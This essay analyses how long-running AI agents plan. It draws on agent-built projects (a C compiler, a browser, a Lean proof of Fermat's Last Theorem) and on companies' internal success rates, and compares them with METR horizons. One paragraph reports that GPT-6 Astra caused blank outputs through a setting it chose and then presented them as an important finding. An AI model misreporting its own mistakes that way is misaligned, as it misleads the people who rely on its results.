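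Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) calls each burst of work a run. An event arrives, and the agent deals with it, saves what happened and sleeps, using no tokens until the next event. The guide lists five parts that make this possible: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. In the stock example, a supplier's reply would arrive in the inbox, and a timer would wake the agent if no reply came by Friday. The memory would hold the quotes and the reason for choosing one. Permissions would stop the agent from ordering before the manager agrees, and its messages would leave through the outbox. Without the inbox, every message would start the agent directly, so two messages arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose one of them.

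Durable execution protects the job against crashes. The runtime, the software that runs the agent's program, records the result of every step that involves the outside world. If the program stops on day 9, it restarts from the beginning, finds the quotes, the approval and the order in the record, skips those steps and goes back to waiting for the goods. Without a record, a program that crashes every ten days on average would have about a 10% chance of getting through 23 days. Like the second watchmaker's stable units, the record preserves finished work after an interruption, but it doesn't change the model's decisions.

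A record doesn't prevent every mistake. If the program crashes after the supplier has received the order but before the runtime has recorded it, the runtime will send the order again, and the supplier has to recognise the duplicate. Prakash also warns that a durable system can still be wrong, because the world changes while the agent waits. Suppose the factory drops a product while the manager is considering the price of its parts. The agent will order parts the factory no longer needs unless it checks again when it resumes.

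The agent replans when something unexpected happens, such as a supplier raising the price after the order, asking a question or not replying. It can respond to each of these based on the current situation. A missing reply is a partial exception, because someone has to set a timer in advance to detect it. That takes a little foresight, but a programmer can write one timer rule that covers all of the agent's orders.

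### A compiler, a browser and a proof

In three well-documented projects, agents had far more to do than place a stock order, and a large part of each plan was available from the start.

| Project | Agents | Time | What people or earlier work supplied | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Nearly 2,000 sessions | The language's definition, Linux as the goal, tests | Automatic tests |
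| Web browser | Hundreds | About a week | Web standards, existing browsers | A judging agent after each cycle |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Dozens | 11 days | A published proof, a coordination platform, a researcher's direction | Lean proof checker |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 60 statements, definitions, 47 proved lemmas | Lean proof checker |

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch for about $20,000. A compiler translates programs into instructions that a processor can run. This one has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The work took about 2,000 sessions, or about 50 lines of finished code per session, so a typical session contributed a very small part of the compiler.

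Carlini's control software was just a short loop that restarts Claude with a prompt whenever a session ends. Most of the human design went into the tests and the working environment, and according to a summary of the project, it worked only because the tests were nearly perfect. This makes sense because nobody is watching the agents, so if a test accepts wrong output, they will build on it.

The compiler also had a familiar design. The C language has a published standard, and textbooks describe the usual stages of a compiler, so an agent could choose a sound structure from memory without comparing alternatives. Cotra classes the compiler among "very well-specified" tasks, and guessed in March 2026 that agents' time horizon on the most precisely specified ones was already above 100 hours. METR's measured horizon for the same model was about 12 hours. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026)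 summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, but saw AI coding as automating implementation and so making design more important.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had to find a way to divide less familiar work. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that hundreds of its agents wrote over a million lines on a single project. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Plushcap) reports that a single agent had failed to build a browser because the task overwhelmed it. Cursor first let its agents coordinate as equals through a shared file, but Plushcap reports that this caused bottlenecks and made the agents risk-averse. An agent that always picks the change most likely to succeed immediately has little reason to start a redesign whose benefits come later.

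Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners study the code and write tasks, and can create more planners for parts of the project. Workers each take one task and finish it without considering the rest. At the end of each cycle, a judging agent decides whether to continue. The next cycle starts fresh, which ZenML describes as a remedy for drift and tunnel vision. Cursor also removed an agent that combined everyone's changes, because it held up the others. The improvement from separate roles fits Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which found that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived equals without a hierarchy.

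Models do much of the planning here, though people decided to have planners. This doesn't show how far ahead the planners look. A planner can list twenty missing browser features and assign one to each worker without comparing different ways of dividing the browser into tasks. Starting each cycle afresh also lets the system replan regularly, so a poor division of tasks may do limited harm if the code is still easy to change.

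Some of Cursor's work needed even less design. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* describes how Cursor's agents moved the company's own interface from the Solid programming framework to React. The job took over three weeks, with 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. It was much larger than the invented file upgrade but similar in kind, because the old interface already defined what the new one had to do.

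In a later version of the system, Cursor used its strongest models as planners and cheaper ones as workers. The Decoder reports that the cheaper models could handle most of the coding. A customer may therefore pay for a strong model at only a few points in a long job. But a strong planner could help by writing clearer instructions as well as by foreseeing more, and these results don't distinguish between the two effects.

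### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

The third project allows a comparison between two attempts at nearly the same job. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026, dozens of agents working with one researcher, Tianyi Peng, rewrote a proof of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean version required 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

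The overall proof strategy came from published work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs a project to formalize a more modern proof, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the Lean version follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and, as far as he understands it, adds no new mathematics. The agents still had to break the argument into many statements small enough to prove, because Lean requires a proof even of steps that a paper can skip as obvious to experts.

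Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains how a platform called Prove2Me solved this. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it follows from. Any agent can split a statement or ask which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each piece has its own file, so agents can work on hundreds of proofs at once without two of them editing the same text. The platform stores the shared plan, and the agents write much of it.

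In November, Anthropic repeated the job with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. One agent led, with instructions to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

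The model had probably taken over some of the planning from the researcher and the platform, since 59 milestones leave most of the work of breaking a proof of this size into steps still to do. But the November prompt also contained part of the plan. It listed the milestones and the final theorem, sketched the classical route in a sentence, and included 47 lemmas that the September run had already proved.

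It also contained the definitions, so the November agents didn't have to choose them for the statements on their list. Choosing definitions is probably the closest match to dividing the records in the data store job, because an awkward definition in a formal proof can make later proofs much harder and may force someone to redo all of them. Lean would not have chosen the definitions for the agents, because it checks whether a proof is valid, and a lemma can have a valid proof even if nobody needs it.

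Other changes make the two runs hard to compare. The second run used a newer model and many more agents, and it gave each agent its own virtual machine. When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Separate machines prevented these failures without improving the agents' plans.

### Results on companies' own research

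Most work has no proof checker or thorough test suite. Figures from inside AI companies give a better idea of how agents do without one. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

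OpenAI's follow-up report, published in November, estimates how often agents finish such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) groups these estimates by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. Deeper planning should help more with longer tasks, so this difference is slight evidence that planning deepened. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If they learned which long tasks agents can handle, success on long tasks would rise without any change in the agents.

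Success also differed by the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring resembles debugging, since the agent notices a problem and responds. Code that runs models for users must share work among many machines and stay fast under heavy traffic, much like the data store. A lack of foresight could therefore explain part of the gap. Unfamiliar internal software, stricter requirements or a difference in task length could also contribute, since the two figures are not adjusted for length.

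eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that high-level planning made up only a small part of what OpenAI's agents did. Most of their work was coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and similar implementation. This is weak evidence about the importance of planning, because an important decision can take ten minutes of a forty-hour job. More informative is eWeek's report that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. If a person stepped in to choose the approach, that person did the planning. If the person only supplied a password, the agent may have planned everything itself.

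Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on work its staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The newer models that Hong tested in November still fell short of the employee standard.

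In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. With foresight, the agent could have prevented this by estimating how much the models would write or by running three trial cases first. It could also have caught the mistake afterward, without foresight, by asking why so many answers were blank.

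Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out, which is a planning weakness in the ordinary sense. Their other example, a cluttered chart that Fable 5.1 made after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's style, has more to do with taste. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, and Epoch AI has begun to automate one of them, making basic charts.

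### Why company figures fall so far below METR's

Naam uses company data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real work. METR hasn't measured every recent model, so Naam estimates their time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The estimate for the best model on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times the figure Naam derives from Google's model card for Gemini 4. These ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

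The ratios depend on which models Naam compares. When the benchmark estimate and the company data cover the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic, whose internal data are much less detailed, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the difference between 33 and 133, but a 33-fold gap would still need explaining.

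Much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of an 80% success rate. If METR's formula is fitted roughly to OpenAI's two October figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands, the curve crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes. If recent models' 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, or 40 hours, the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's figures is about 18 times shorter. Two bands are very little data for fitting a curve, but the fit suggests that the gap is much smaller at 50% than at 80%.

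The 80% horizon is so short because success in OpenAI's data falls slowly as tasks get longer. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would have reduced success from 46% to 21%, but OpenAI reports 35%. Length seems to explain little about these failures. The kind of task probably matters more, as the difference between monitoring and serving code suggests. Some failures will also occur even on short tasks.

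Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks that researchers assign were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. METR's tasks have stated success criteria, and people have shown that most of them can be done.

The two sets of human times also mean different things. METR times professionals who are new to a project, while a company may estimate how long the work would take someone who knows it well. If a newcomer needs four hours for a job that an experienced colleague can do in one, METR would call it a four-hour task and the company a one-hour task. This difference alone could make the company's horizons look four times shorter. OpenAI's measure also counts as successes only tasks that agents finish without human intervention,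 so a researcher who steps in to save time can turn a likely success into a failure.

For these reasons, a ratio of 133 is weak evidence of how much worse agents are at real work. But the company data make it hard to believe that an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks can take over a typical week of research, though they don't show that shallow planning is why it can't.

### Whether planning is moving into the models

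Newer models need less help with some jobs. Carlini reports that the early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that could pass large test suites. Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the newest models did about as well without a simulation program as with one. The November proof needed neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's steering. In each case, though, better execution or knowledge from training could have reduced the need for help.

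Costs have changed in a similar way. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. Either foreseeing more problems or being slightly more reliable would save a model more on long tasks, because small gains in accuracy per step matter most over many steps.

Some improvements make it easier for people to keep planning during a run. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* advertises that users of its coding agent can correct the course of a long run without losing the progress so far. If corrections are easy, a customer can put off decisions until the agent has done enough work for the customer to see what matters. Both the agent and the customer then need less foresight.

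The clearest test would be to give an older and a newer model the same unfamiliar jobs, with and without an expert's plan, in the same harness. In an invented example, the older model succeeds on 30% of the jobs alone and 60% with the plan. If the newer model succeeds on 65% alone and 70% with the plan, it has apparently learned to do most of what the expert's plan did for the older model. If it succeeds on 50% alone and 85% with the plan, it has mainly become better at carrying plans out, and the expert's plan helps at least as much as before.

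Existing projects would need only small changes to provide similar evidence. Anthropic could repeat the Fermat run with 20 milestones, then five, then only the theorem, and see when the agents fail. Cursor could replace its strong planners with weaker models and use the strong models as workers. If weak planners hurt results much more than weak workers did, and the difference grew with project size, planning would be a real limit. To find out whether the limit was lookahead, Cursor would also have to check whether the better planners compared different ways to divide the work before choosing one.

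Companies could also sort the interventions they already record, separating those where a person chose between approaches from those where a person supplied missing facts, gave permission or corrected a careless mistake. This would show which kind of help agents still need. To find a trend, a company would have to follow the same kinds of jobs over time, because people tend to give better agents harder work. An agent that needs as much advice as it did last year may now be doing jobs that nobody would have given it then.
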